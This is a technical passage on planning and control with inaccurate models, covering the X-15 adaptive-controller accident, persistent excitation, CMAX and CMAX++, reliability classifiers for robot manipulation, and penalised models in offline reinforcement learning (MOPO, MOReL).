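- *Parameter projection* keeps the gain within fixed limits, such as 0 to 10. The designer has to choose the limit without knowing exactly where instability begins, since that depends on the dynamics missing from the model.
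- Slower adaptation, with $\gamma = 0.1$, stretches the 20 minutes to more than three hours. It delays this kind of drift without stopping it, and the controller also takes longer to respond to real changes.

### The loss of the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew both in ordinary air and at altitudes where its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which adjusted the controller's gain directly instead of fitting a model of the aircraft. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it whenever the oscillation exceeded a set size.

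NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and rates the system better than the fixed-gain alternative for flights out of the atmosphere. But the oscillation was an unreliable guide to the right gain. Electrical noise could make the system lower the gain too far. Large commands could mask the oscillation, so the system raised the gain too far. On two flights, the pilot briefly lost control of roll after the control surfaces failed to keep up with the commands. One cause was that the gain was already at its upper limit, which was far too high for the flight conditions. A fixed limit can't prevent this if the highest safe gain changes during the flight.

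On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to 266,000 feet. A minute after launch, sparking in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the MH-96 began to oscillate seven seconds later, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, killing Adams.

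In NASA's accounts, the adaptive system destroyed the aircraft after the spin, but the accounts differ on why the aircraft entered it. NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams* reports the original accident board's view that Adams let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. The biography describes his instruments as working accurately.

Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the equipment and the ground crew. They say that managers hadn't required tests of the experiment that caused the sparking, and that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance. They find no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the planned manoeuvres. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction, and that the final oscillation probably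 wouldn't have happened if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise attributes the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions.

A photo caption from Edwards Air Force Base, *X-15 in flight*, quotes a NASA report that an X-15 crashed "due to a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". This explanation is too simple, because the aircraft went into a spin before the oscillation began, and the spin had other causes.

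In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller. When one control surface lost 80 percent of its effect, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and later went into a spin. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same failure. It calculates how much of the error comes from control surfaces that have reached their limits, and adapts only to the rest.

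Simulating one kind of failure can't establish Dydek and colleagues' claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with their controller. The simulation also didn't reproduce the excessive wing rocking before Adams's spin or his recovery from the spin, and it couldn't test how a pilot would have responded to the new controller.

### Too little information to learn from

A controller that works well produces little data about how the system would respond to anything else. Take the linear system

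$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t,$$

and suppose the controller always sets $u_t = -0.5x_t$. The next state is then $(a - 0.5b)x_t$. If the state shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step, the data show that $a - 0.5b = 0.6$, but not what $a$ and $b$ are. An estimate of $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$ fits perfectly, and so do the values $a = 2.6$ and $b = 4$. If the first pair were right, changing the control to $u_t = -1.1x_t$ would bring the state to zero in one step. If the second pair is right, the same change makes the state 1.8 times as large at every step, with its sign reversed.

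To learn both numbers, the system needs inputs that vary enough to separate their effects. Engineers call this condition *persistent excitation*. If $\varphi_t$ is the pair $(x_t, u_t)$, there must be a window of $N$ steps and a positive number $\alpha$ such that

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} \left(w^\top \varphi_i\right)^2 \ge \alpha$$

for every starting time $t$ and every vector $w$ of length 1. In the example, $0.5x_t + u_t$ is always zero, so the sum is zero for one choice of $w$ and the condition fails. It also fails if the controller brings the state to zero and keeps it there, because both signals disappear.

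In that case, it is safest to stop updating, because further updates would mostly follow noise. The MH-96 had a similar problem during development. When the aircraft was barely moving, slack in the control linkage hid the oscillation that the system relied on, and the gain drifted too high. The next larger movement then made the pilot's controls shake. NASA reports that engineers changed the system to lower the gain before the pilot would notice the shaking.

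The usual remedy is to add small random probes to the control. If the measurement noise and the probes both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the system can estimate $b$ with a standard error of 0.1 after about 100 steps. Probes half as large need about 400 steps. Larger probes save time but push the system further from where it should be. This may be dangerous, so some methods explore only within a safety limit. Probes also have to avoid frequencies where the model is wrong. In one of Rohrs's counterexamples, the command itself was a sine wave at the frequency where the lags missing from the model made the system unstable.

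Sometimes the information needed to update a model isn't worth collecting. Esponda and Pouzo point to earlier work in economics showing that a decision maker can make the best available choice and still keep false beliefs, because testing them would mean giving up too much. Vemula's thesis makes a related argument about robots, which often can't spend hours collecting data. He argues that if a robot only has to finish a task, it can do so with much less data by using a penalised model.

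## Marking transitions found wrong during execution

When a move doesn't lead where the model predicted, CMAX (Vemula et al., 2020) penalizes that move and plans again, but it never corrects the model. The method is meant for models that a robot can't easily change mid-task, such as physics simulators and libraries of precomputed movements. Vemula's blog post *CMAX* (2020) notes that roboticists had often used the idea as a hack. In 2011, for example, a team "poisoned" the cost function of a footstep planner to keep the robot LittleDog off terrain that its model described badly.

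### The algorithm

For a small set of states, CMAX repeats four steps until the robot reaches the goal:

1. Plan from the current state with the penalised model, and take the first action.
2. Compare the new state with the predicted one.
3. If they differ, add the state and action to the set $X_t$ of marked transitions.
4. Raise the cost of that transition to $|S|$, the number of states.

The planner therefore works with the cost

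$$\tilde c(s,a) = \begin{cases} |S| & \text{if } (s,a) \in X_t \\ c(s,a) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where every ordinary cost $c(s,a)$ is at most 1.

The penalty has to be this high to ensure that the planner uses a marked transition only if the model contains no unmarked route to the goal. An unmarked route that never visits a state twice has at most $|S| - 1$ moves, so it costs at most $|S| - 1$, which is less than the cost of a single marked transition.

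On the icy grid from the introduction, the penalty is 10. The table follows the robot from cell 1 to the charger in cell 4, with ice in cells 3 and 5.

| Move | Robot's cell | Planned cost to charger | Action | Predicted cell | Actual cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Right | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Right | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Right | 4 | 5 (marked) |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | Left | 4 | 3 (marked) |
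| 5 | 3 | 3 | Down | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | Right | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | Up | 4 | 4 |

Before move 5, the robot is back in cell 3. The rightward move now costs 10 and the detour through cells 8 and 9 costs 3, so the robot takes the detour. If the penalty were only 2, it would choose the slide again, then the slide back, and repeat the two forever.

Moving left from cell 3 also causes a slide, but the robot never tries that move and doesn't need that information. If the robot keeps its two marks for a second trip from cell 1, the trip takes five moves, the fewest possible on this grid.

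### What CMAX guarantees

The guarantee depends on one main assumption: at every point in the run, the model must contain a route from the robot's current state to the goal that uses no marked transition. Errors that the robot hasn't found yet don't count against it. The initial estimates of the cost to the goal must also be consistent with each other and never too high. Under these conditions, the robot reaches the goal in at most $|S|^2$ steps. If it searches the whole state space before each move, the limit is

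$$|S|\,(|X| + 1),$$

where $|X|$ is the number of transitions that the model gets wrong.

With a full search, the robot follows the optimal route in the penalised model until it arrives or finds a new error. Each stretch takes at most $|S|$ steps, because the route never repeats a state. The robot can find at most $|X|$ errors, so there are at most $|X| + 1$ stretches. The grid has ten states and three wrong transitions (right from cell 3, left from cell 3 and left from cell 5), so the limit is $10 \times 4 = 40$ steps, and the robot needed seven.

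On larger problems, a full search takes too long, so CMAX examines only a fixed number of states before each move. It takes the first step towards the most promising state at the edge of the search and updates its cost estimates for the states it has examined. If the robot wanders into a dead end, the estimates there rise until another direction looks better. They can rise only so far, so the robot can't wander forever. Vemula and colleagues take the limit of $|S|^2$ steps from earlier work on this type of search.

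The assumption is hard to check in advance because it depends on where the robot will be and which errors it will have found by then. CMAX also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If outcomes were random, CMAX would mark a good transition as wrong after one unlucky result and never remove the mark.

### When one error makes a model useless

CMAX's penalised model comes from *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018). Jiang studied a learner that has $H$ steps per attempt and may face random outcomes. He proved that an almost entirely correct model doesn't always reduce the number of real-world attempts the learner needs.

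Suppose a reward lies behind a wall of 1,000 segments, one of which is a hidden gate. A model that shows a solid wall is wrong about only one transition, but the learner still has to try the segments one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts on average. A model that shows one gate in the wrong place is no better, because once the learner tries that segment and corrects the model, the model shows a solid wall.

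A model that shows the real gate and five false ones has more errors but is far more useful, because the learner wastes at most five attempts. Jiang's condition distinguishes the two models. It requires the model's best predicted return to be at least as high as the best real return, whichever combination of errors the learner corrects. If a model violates this condition, Jiang's guarantee weakens gradually. Each partly corrected model predicts a best return, and the learner is still sure to do about as well as the lowest of these.

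Jiang gives two algorithms, one that repairs the model and one that penalises it. Both run the best policy for the current model and compare its average real return with the predicted one. If the two are close, the algorithm stops. If the real return is much lower, the policy must regularly use transitions that the model gets wrong, since otherwise the prediction would have been about right. Running the policy therefore also collects data about the errors that made the prediction too high.

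Once the repairing algorithm has enough data on a transition, it replaces the model's prediction with the observed frequencies. The penalising algorithm first tests whether the prediction is wrong. If so, it treats the transition as the end of the attempt, with no further reward. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the guaranteed return, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithms need at most about

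$$\frac{|X|^2 H^4}{\varepsilon^3} \;\text{(repair)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|X|^2 H^2}{\varepsilon^3} \;\text{(penalise)}$$

attempts, where $|X|$ now counts transitions whose error exceeds a small threshold. The total number of states doesn't appear in either formula.

For $H = 10$, the limit for repairing is at least 100 times as high. Both formulas are upper limits, so this doesn't show that repairing needs more data. Jiang attributes the $H^4$ to a difficulty in the proof, which arises because the repaired model depends on random data, while a penalised model can take only a limited number of forms.

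Penalising also has a drawback that the formulas don't show. Its guaranteed return is never higher than the one for repairing, and can be much lower. In one of Jiang's examples, the model places the gate correctly but predicts that anyone who passes through it will land directly on the reward, when in reality the learner still has to walk there. The repairing algorithm corrects the landing point and keeps using the gate, while the penalising algorithm blocks it. Because the gate is the only way to the reward, the penalising algorithm can no longer guarantee a useful return.

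Jiang also proves that the learner has to alternate between the model and the real world. No algorithm that chooses how to collect all its data without consulting the model can achieve limits of this kind, even when the model satisfies the conditions. The first limitation he lists is the assumption that a huge problem contains only a few errors, which may be unrealistic.

### Marking a region around each error

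A robot arm with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so marking single states would help very little. For large problems, CMAX marks a ball of radius $\delta$ around each error. The mark applies only to the action that failed. If the robot moves forward and hits something, the planner penalizes moving forward throughout the ball, but not moving back or sideways. CMAX uses a residual test to identify errors.

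The number of errors the robot has to find then depends on how many balls it takes to cover all the wrong transitions. Suppose the model omits a flat obstacle 1 metre wide. Covering the places where the robot can run into it takes at least five balls with a radius of 10 cm, or at least 50 with a radius of 1 cm. The number of balls can grow exponentially with the dimension of the space.

A large radius means fewer collisions but can block good routes. If the robot bumps into both posts of a doorway 40 cm wide, two balls of radius 25 cm cover the whole opening. The guarantee therefore needs a stronger assumption, that a route always exists at least $\delta$ away from every known error. It also assumes exact cost estimates stored in a table, whereas the large-scale tests used approximations.

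Vemula and colleagues varied the radius in a simulated pushing task, with 10 trials for each value. Performance was poor when the radius was very large or very small. They had to tune the radius for each task, which they list as a limitation.

### The 2020 tests

In the main pushing test, a gripper had to push a cube across a table to a target. The model left out the obstacles on the table, which stopped the gripper or the cube on contact. Each method had 20 trials of up to 1,000 steps. Two of the competing methods learned a correction to the model's predictions, one with a neural network and the other by averaging the errors observed nearby. A third, Q-learning, learns how good each action is by trial and error, without planning in a model.

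| Method | Successful trials (%) | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 80 | 192 |
| Model correction, nearby errors | 50 | 533 |
| Model correction, neural network | 15 | 348 |
| Q-learning | 45 | 441 |
| Planner that knew the obstacles | 85 | 364 |

Without obstacles, all the methods succeeded in 90 or 95 percent of trials, so the differences with obstacles come from how the methods handled the model's errors. CMAX's lead over the neural network, 16 successes against 3, is too large to be luck. Its lead over the other correction method, 16 against 10, is less certain. CMAX took fewer steps than the planner whose model included the obstacles, because that planner started with cost estimates for an empty table and spent many steps revising them.

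Avoidance suits this task well because a push into an obstacle achieves nothing. The robot loses nothing by never trying that push again, and it would have no reason to try it even if it could predict the result accurately.

The other large simulated test used a seven-joint arm with one broken joint. CMAX succeeded in all 10 trials, and a planner that corrected its model succeeded in 3. But that planner stored its corrections and cost estimates for one state at a time, in a space of ten million states, while CMAX generalised to nearby states. The result is therefore stronger evidence that generalising helps than that avoiding errors works better than correcting them.

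Vemula and colleagues also ran CMAX on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In one task, the robot had to move a heavy dumbbell that was modeled as light. The arm couldn't lift it over an obstacle, so it carried it behind the obstacle instead. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for an object that was light. With a broken shoulder joint, the robot took 13 steps instead of 10. These runs show that CMAX works on a real robot, but they didn't compare it with another method.

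A test on an icy 100-by-100 grid compared marking with updating more fairly, because a planner can correct a wrong move in a tabular model as easily as it can mark it. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal over 50 random grids, with standard errors.

| Share of icy cells | CMAX | Planner that updates its model | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 ± 4 | 78 ± 4 | 3,914 ± 303 |
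| 40% | 231 ± 18 | 219 ± 18 | 1,220 ± 103 |
| 80% | 2,869 ± 331 | 2,185 ± 249 | 996 ± 108 |

At 40 percent ice, the difference between CMAX and the updating planner was well within the margin of error. At 80 percent, the updating planner was 24 percent faster, a gap of about 1.7 standard errors if the runs were independent, so the difference is probably real. Q-learning clearly beat both, because a planner that starts with a mostly wrong model has to discover the errors one by one.

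Avoidance did best where the model was mostly right, the wrong transitions weren't needed, and learning what they really did would have taken a lot of data. Vemula and colleagues argue that a robot may need $N$ observations to learn one transition in an $N$-dimensional space, but only one to see that the prediction was wrong. In a table of deterministic moves, one observation is enough to do both, so avoidance loses its advantage, and the updating planner can also use the ice as a shortcut.

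### When every route needs a marked transition

Suppose the arm whose model treats a heavy object as light has to move that object to a higher table. Every route involves lifting the object, and some lifts fall short of the predicted height. CMAX marks those transitions as wrong and starts searching for a way to reach the higher table without lifting.

The same problem occurs on a race track with icy patches, if every action inside a patch makes the robot skid. The penalty is finite, so the planner can still choose a marked transition when there are no unmarked ones left. But if all the moves out of a patch are marked, they carry the same penalty, and the planner ranks them by predictions that have already proved wrong. If the move with the best prediction leaves the robot where it is, the robot will repeat it forever.

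An optimistic starting model doesn't prevent this. In an epilogue, *CMAX* states that for small problems such a model ensures that an unmarked route always remains. The lifting task is a counterexample to that reasoning. A model that treats a heavy object as light is optimistic because it makes the task look easier than it is, but marking the necessary lifts still removes every unmarked route.

### CMAX++

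The follow-up by Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev (2020), *CMAX++*, lets the planner use marked transitions again. When a transition from $s$ by action $a$ leads to an unexpected state $s'$, the system stores

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + V(s'),$$

which is the cost of the move plus the estimated cost of getting from $s'$ to the goal. It stores this number without recording $s'$ itself, and the model's predictions again stay the same.

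During a search, the planner treats a marked transition as a step to an unknown state. It adds the stored $Q$ to the cost of the path up to that transition and compares the total with the totals for other routes. If the marked transition gives the lowest total, the search stops there, because the planner cannot predict what comes after it.

Suppose somebody moves the charger on the grid to cell 5. The robot moves right from cell 3, expecting to reach cell 4, but slides to the charger. The stored cost of that move is $1 + 0 = 1$, so the robot uses the slide as a shortcut on the next trip, whereas CMAX would avoid it. But the stored cost, like a value-equivalent model, is valid for only one goal.

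The guarantee for CMAX++ replaces CMAX's main assumption with an easier one. The model must be optimistic, meaning that at every state

$$\hat V^*(s) \le V^*(s),$$

where $\hat V^*$ is the lowest cost to the goal according to the model and $V^*$ is the true lowest cost. In the blog post *CMAX++* (2020), Vemula explains that a robot with such a model is never "pleasantly surprised". The model may leave out a real obstacle but must not include one that doesn't exist. The shortcut to cell 5 fails this test, because the model predicts two moves from cell 3 and the slide takes only one. The robot found the shortcut because it happened to lie on its planned route.

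With an optimistic model, a robot using CMAX++ reaches the goal in at most $|S|^3$ steps on every repetition of the task, and its route becomes optimal with enough repetitions. The step limit comes from an analysis of Q-learning, because CMAX++ behaves like Q-learning if the model is wrong everywhere. For ten states, the limit is 1,000 steps, compared with 100 for CMAX under its stronger assumption.

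### Switching between avoiding and learning

Learning accurate costs for marked transitions can take many attempts, during which the robot may do worse than if it had simply avoided them. Adaptive CMAX++ therefore computes two plans before each move. One avoids marked transitions and has an estimated cost of $\tilde V(s)$. The other uses the stored costs and has an estimated cost of $V(s)$. On repetition $i$, the robot follows the first plan if

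$$\tilde V(s) \le \alpha_i V(s)$$

and the second otherwise. The factor $\alpha_i$ starts high and falls towards 1. If avoidance costs 12 and the learned route costs 4, the robot avoids the marked transitions while $\alpha_i$ is 5, but uses them once it has fallen to 2.

Vemula and colleagues tested all three versions on 10 simulated tracks, each with five icy patches, for 200 laps per track. CMAX did well in the early laps but then got stuck on the ice, and it finished all the laps on only 2 tracks. CMAX++ and the adaptive version finished on all 10, and the adaptive version took the fewest steps. How fast $\alpha_i$ fell made little difference, except that a very rapid fall led to a period of learning around lap 50 that took many extra steps. They didn't test a method that corrects its model, because recomputing the robot's 66 basic movements during the run would have been too slow.

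The heavy-object test did include such methods. A simulated arm had to complete the task 20 times in a row, with up to 500 steps per repetition. The table shows the success rate over five set-ups and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

| Method | Repetition 1 | Repetition 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 100%, 17.8 steps | 20%, 15 steps |
| CMAX++ | 100%, 17 steps | 100%, 10.8 steps |
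| Adaptive CMAX++ | 100%, 17.8 steps | 100%, 10.6 steps |
| Model correction, nearby errors | 100%, 40.6 steps | 100%, 12.4 steps |
| Model correction, neural network | 100%, 56 steps | 40%, 37.5 steps |
| Q-learning | 100%, 172.4 steps | 80%, 10.2 steps |

CMAX++ solved the problem that stopped CMAX. Correcting the model from nearby errors also succeeded every time and was almost as fast by the end. Its main disadvantage was that it took more than twice as many steps as CMAX++ in the first repetition. The adaptive version of CMAX++ was designed to avoid a slow start, but CMAX++ didn't have one here, and in repetition 10 it needed 10.6 steps while the adaptive version needed 17. There were only five set-ups, so small differences like these are weak evidence.

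Vemula's 2022 thesis, *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees on Task Completeness*, also analyses how far plans fall short of the best possible plan. When the model's errors are large, using it unchanged can produce very poor plans. Changing the planner's behaviour during execution, as CMAX and CMAX++ do, can substantially reduce the shortfall.

### Marking similar situations

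A ball around an error contains only nearby states. If a heavy load pulls a robot off course and it scrapes one table edge, it will probably scrape the next edge too, but a mark at the first edge doesn't affect plans near the second. Faroni and Berenson (2024), in *Online Adaptation of Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Inaccurate Models*, address this by penalising transitions in surroundings similar to those where the error occurred, however far away they are.

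Their system starts with a model deviation estimator built before the run. The robot plans a path with low predicted error and stops if it strays too far from that path. The system then looks for moves with unusually large errors and labels them unreliable. For each move the robot has made, the system also stores a *context*, made up of the predicted error and a rough map of the obstacles around the robot.

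When the planner considers a new transition $\tau$, it compares the context with those of past moves on a scale from 0 to 1. From the similarities, it estimates the probability $p$ that the new transition is unreliable. Suppose the most similar past move was unreliable, with a similarity of 0.8, and the next was fine, with a similarity of 0.5. Then $p = 0.8$. If the labels were the other way round, the reliable move would have most of the weight, and $p$ would be $(1 - 0.8) \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The cost of the transition is

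$$c(\tau) = \text{predicted error} + pC + (1-p)\,\hat e(\tau),$$

where $C$ is a penalty, set to 10 in the tests, and $\hat e(\tau)$ is the average error of past moves, weighted by similarity. With a predicted error of 0.02 and an average past error of 0.05, the first case costs 8.03 and the second about 1.07. Unlike CMAX, this method penalises transitions that the robot has never tried anywhere nearby, and it adjusts the penalty to the strength of the evidence.

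The planner grows a tree of random movements from the start until a branch reaches the goal. Penalizing unreliable movements has little effect if the planner rarely samples alternatives, so the system also samples fewer movements from groups that contain unreliable ones.

Faroni and Berenson compared the full method with a planner that kept minimising its original error estimate. A run counted as a failure if the robot hadn't reached the goal after replanning 10 times. In two simulated tests with a drifting robot, the full method succeeded in 97 and 75 percent of 30 trials, and the original planner in 40 and 27 percent. Changing only the quantity being minimised gave 90 percent success in the easier test but did no better than the original planner in the harder one. Changing only the sampling gave 93 and 54 percent.

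On a real seven-joint arm carrying a 3.6 kg dumbbell, the success rate was 46 percent with the full method and 27 percent without it. With 30 runs each, this is about 14 successes against 8, so the improvement could be partly chance. The tests also didn't include CMAX, so they don't compare marking by context with marking by distance.

The method is not guaranteed to reach the goal, and engineers have to define similarity for each task. Defining it by nearby obstacles is a good choice when the errors come from collisions, but would not help on the icy grid, where an icy cell and a dry one can have exactly the same surroundings. Faroni and Berenson leave learning the definition from data to future work.

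## Marking unreliable regions before acting

A robot that uses CMAX finds each error in its model by acting on it, which is acceptable if a mistake only adds a few extra steps. If the first mistake could damage the robot or whatever it is handling, the unreliable regions have to be marked before the task starts. The marks can be based on practice runs, gaps in recorded data, or a designer's knowledge of which parts of the model are guesses.

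### Classifying moves as reliable or unreliable

McConachie, Power and colleagues (2020), in *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning*, studied a robot that uses two grippers to move a rope past hooks. Simulating the whole rope during planning would be slow, so their model tracks only an imaginary elastic band that follows the shortest path through the rope between the grippers. The band shows when the grippers are too far apart. But it has no slack, so the model can't predict that a loose loop will catch on a hook.

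To find out where this matters, they made and carried out 4,190 plans in a simulated scene with one hook, without marking any regions as unreliable. They labelled a move as reliable if the predicted band was close to the real one both before and after the move. Of the 562,177 moves, 32 percent were unreliable. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from a 3D map of nearby obstacles and the band's position before and after the move. It classified 91 percent of held-out moves correctly.

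The planner builds a tree of random moves and checks each one with the classifier. It keeps every move that the classifier rates as reliable, and keeps an unreliable one with probability

$$e^{-kp},$$

where $p$ is the classifier's accuracy and $k$ is a constant. With $k = 10$ and $p = 0.91$, this is about 1 in 9,000. McConachie and colleagues also tried banning unreliable moves outright, but from some starting positions the classifier then rejected every move and the planner found nothing. The small chance of acceptance lets the planner get past a false alarm if it searches for long enough.

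The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials per scene, with and without the classifier.

| Scene | Successes without | Successes with | Planning time without (s) | Planning time with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hook, short rope | 18 | 30 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
| One hook, regular rope | 20 | 29 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| One hook, long rope | 23 | 29 | 6.8 | 51.9 |
| One hook, very long rope | 18 | 27 | 12.4 | 15.4 |
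| Several hooks | 9 | 13 | 11.5 | 44.1 |
| Hook beside a narrow slit | 0 | 20 | 3.7 | 28.7 |
| Engine | 1 | 10 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

In total, successes rose from 89 to 158 out of 210. All the training data came from the scene with one hook and the regular rope, but the classifier also worked on ropes and obstacles it hadn't seen. The improvement with several hooks is small enough that it could be due to chance.

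Planning usually took longer, partly because each check takes time and partly because avoiding the marked regions makes the problem harder. In another test, a three-jointed arm had a first joint too weak to hold the arm out horizontally. Without the classifier, the planner took about 2 milliseconds to find a straight path between two positions, but the arm sometimes couldn't follow it. With the classifier, the planner had to search for a way round the horizontal position, which took about 7 seconds.

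Once a predicted band had drifted away from the real one, McConachie and colleagues also labelled the moves that followed as unreliable, because those moves could no longer test the model fairly. The drift often began when the rope touched something, so as a side effect the classifier learned to treat contact in general as unreliable. That helps a robot get past hooks, but would be a problem in a task that requires the rope to touch an object.

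A planner that avoids unreliable moves also needs a way to recover if the robot ends up where the model is unreliable. In *Learning Where to Trust Unreliable Models in an Unstructured World for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2021), Mitrano, McConachie and Berenson learned a model of a rope moving in free space, trained a classifier to predict where that model remained valid near obstacles, and added a recovery method for states where it didn't. The combination did significantly better than trusting the learned model everywhere.

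### Switching to another model

A task may require a move that the robot's main model gets wrong. *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models* (LaGrassa and Kroemer, 2022) gives the planner several models and learns where each one is accurate. A *model precondition* is the set of transitions for which a model's estimated error is below a threshold. For each transition, the planner uses the fastest model whose precondition covers it, and it discards the transition if no precondition does.

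In the main test, a robot arm had to put a steel rod into a partly closed drawer. It had a simple model of picking up and placing objects that left out the drawer, a simple model of the drawer that left out the rods, and a much slower physics simulator that covered both. The simulator wasn't always the most accurate. When the robot opened the drawer, the drawer model was off by 2.1 cm on average, the simulator by 7.0 cm and the pick-and-place model by 16.0 cm. The planner could therefore combine the two simple models, although neither could represent the whole task.

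To make the error estimators lean towards distrust, LaGrassa and Kroemer train them with an uneven loss. If $e$ is the true error and $\hat e$ the estimate, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} c_1\,(e - \hat e)^2 & \text{if the estimate is too low} \\ c_2\,(e - \hat e)^2 & \text{if the estimate is too high,} \end{cases}$$

where $c_1$ is larger than $c_2$. With $c_1 = 4$ and $c_2 = 1$, for example, underestimating an error by 1 cm counts as much as overestimating it by 2 cm.

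Planning with model preconditions took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 103 seconds for a planner that used only the simulator. In an easier task with an open box, it took 0.4 seconds instead of 31. Planning with the pick-and-place model alone took 0.2 seconds in the box task, but the plans often failed. That model treats a held rod as rigidly attached to the gripper, so the planner often chose to hold the rod by one end, and the real rod then swung round and fell. Plans made with model preconditions avoided those grasps and were among the most successful. The tests used only ten starting positions per task, so the speed difference is clearer than any small differences in reliability.

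Learning a precondition takes real trials, some of which fail. To reduce the number of trials, LaGrassa and colleagues have their planner propose several routes to a goal, and the robot takes one with low predicted error, high uncertainty about the error, or both. The system also becomes stricter during training, so the robot tries doubtful moves early on and avoids them later. A move passes the system's test if $\mu + \beta\sigma < d_{\max}$, where $\mu$ is the estimated error, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\beta$ rises from about −2 to about 2 over training. With a threshold $d_{\max}$ of 0.1, a move with an estimated error of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05 passes at the start, because $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$, and fails at the end, because $0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25$.

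In the real plant-watering task, the reported improvement was about 80 percent after four practice runs of about three minutes each. Each success rate was based on only five problems, so a single pour could change it by 20 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from practising on routes that led to the goal. Choosing the most informative of those routes clearly helped in simulation, but helped only modestly with the real plant.

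### Penalising what the data don't cover

In *offline* reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed record, such as data on past medical treatments or the logs of an older controller, and can't try anything before it is put to use. Since it can't collect new data to correct its model, a planner that exploits an error will keep exploiting it.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each reward that the model predicts:

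$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error on that transition, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The predicted transitions are unchanged, so this is a penalised model whose penalty varies with the estimated error.

Their choice of $\lambda$ comes from asking how far a policy's predicted return can be from its real one. They show that the gap is the sum of the mistakes the model makes about the value of the next state, over all the steps the policy takes in the model, with later steps discounted. If $u$ measures total variation distance and rewards lie between 0 and 1, each mistake is at most $\gamma u/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting, as in the simulation lemma. The penalty that covers it has

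$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, every policy's real return is at least as high as its penalised return. The planner then maximises a guaranteed minimum instead of a prediction that may be too high.

A second guarantee follows from this. The real return of the planner's policy falls short of any other policy's by at most twice that other policy's total penalty, summed over its whole course. One total covers the penalty itself, and the second covers the possibility that the model underrates that policy. So if some good policy stays where the model is accurate, the planner will find one nearly as good. The guarantee is weak if every good policy has to cross a region with little data.

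The penalty only helps if the model's errors differ between plans. In the two-corridor example, the model is off by 0.01 in both corridors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so the penalty cuts the reward for each delivery from 1 to 0.01. The penalised return is about 1 for the corridor that the model wrongly predicts is safe, and about 0.5 for the other one. The guarantee holds, because the real return of about 50 is above 1, but the robot still chooses the wrong corridor.

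In practice, nobody has an estimate $u$ that is certain to be large enough. MOPO derives it from the spread of an ensemble's predictions, which can be far too small, and its users tune $\lambda$. The guarantee therefore motivates the method but doesn't cover the version people run.

*MOReL* (2020), which appeared at the same time, divides transitions into known and unknown ones. Known transitions follow the learned model. Unknown ones lead to an extra state called HALT, which has a low reward and no way out:

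$$\tilde P(s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat P(s,a) & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is known} \\ \text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown.} \end{cases}$$

According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version marks a transition as unknown if the predictions of any two models in an ensemble differ by more than a threshold. In the earlier example, five models predicted that a move on an unfamiliar surface would cover between 0.6 and 1.6 cells. The largest difference is 1 cell, so a threshold of 0.3 would mark the move as unknown.

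HALT has to be worse than continuing. On the icy grid, where every move gives a reward of −1, a HALT state with a reward of 0 would attract the robot. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent construction that ends the run with no further reward, and notes that MOReL often adds a large negative reward.

*Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) summarises MOReL's guarantee as depending on how well the data represent the starting states, how large the model's error is on known transitions, and how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region. The later the policy enters that region, the more heavily the remaining return is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a best policy that enters after 50 steps has less than 1 percent of its possible return still to come, so avoiding the region loses little return. If it enters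 after 5 steps, the share is 59 percent.

A soft penalty and a hard cut-off lead to different plans when a good route has one doubtful step. Suppose a familiar route earns 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 5 with $\gamma = 0.9$. Another route earns 1 per step, for a total of 10, but its first step is doubtful. If MOPO's penalty for that step is 2, the second route is worth 8 and the planner takes it. In MOReL, that step leads to HALT, so the planner stays on the familiar route. Yu and colleagues see a potential benefit in the soft penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states. The hard cut-off is better if the doubtful step turns out to cause serious harm, such as a fall down the stairs.

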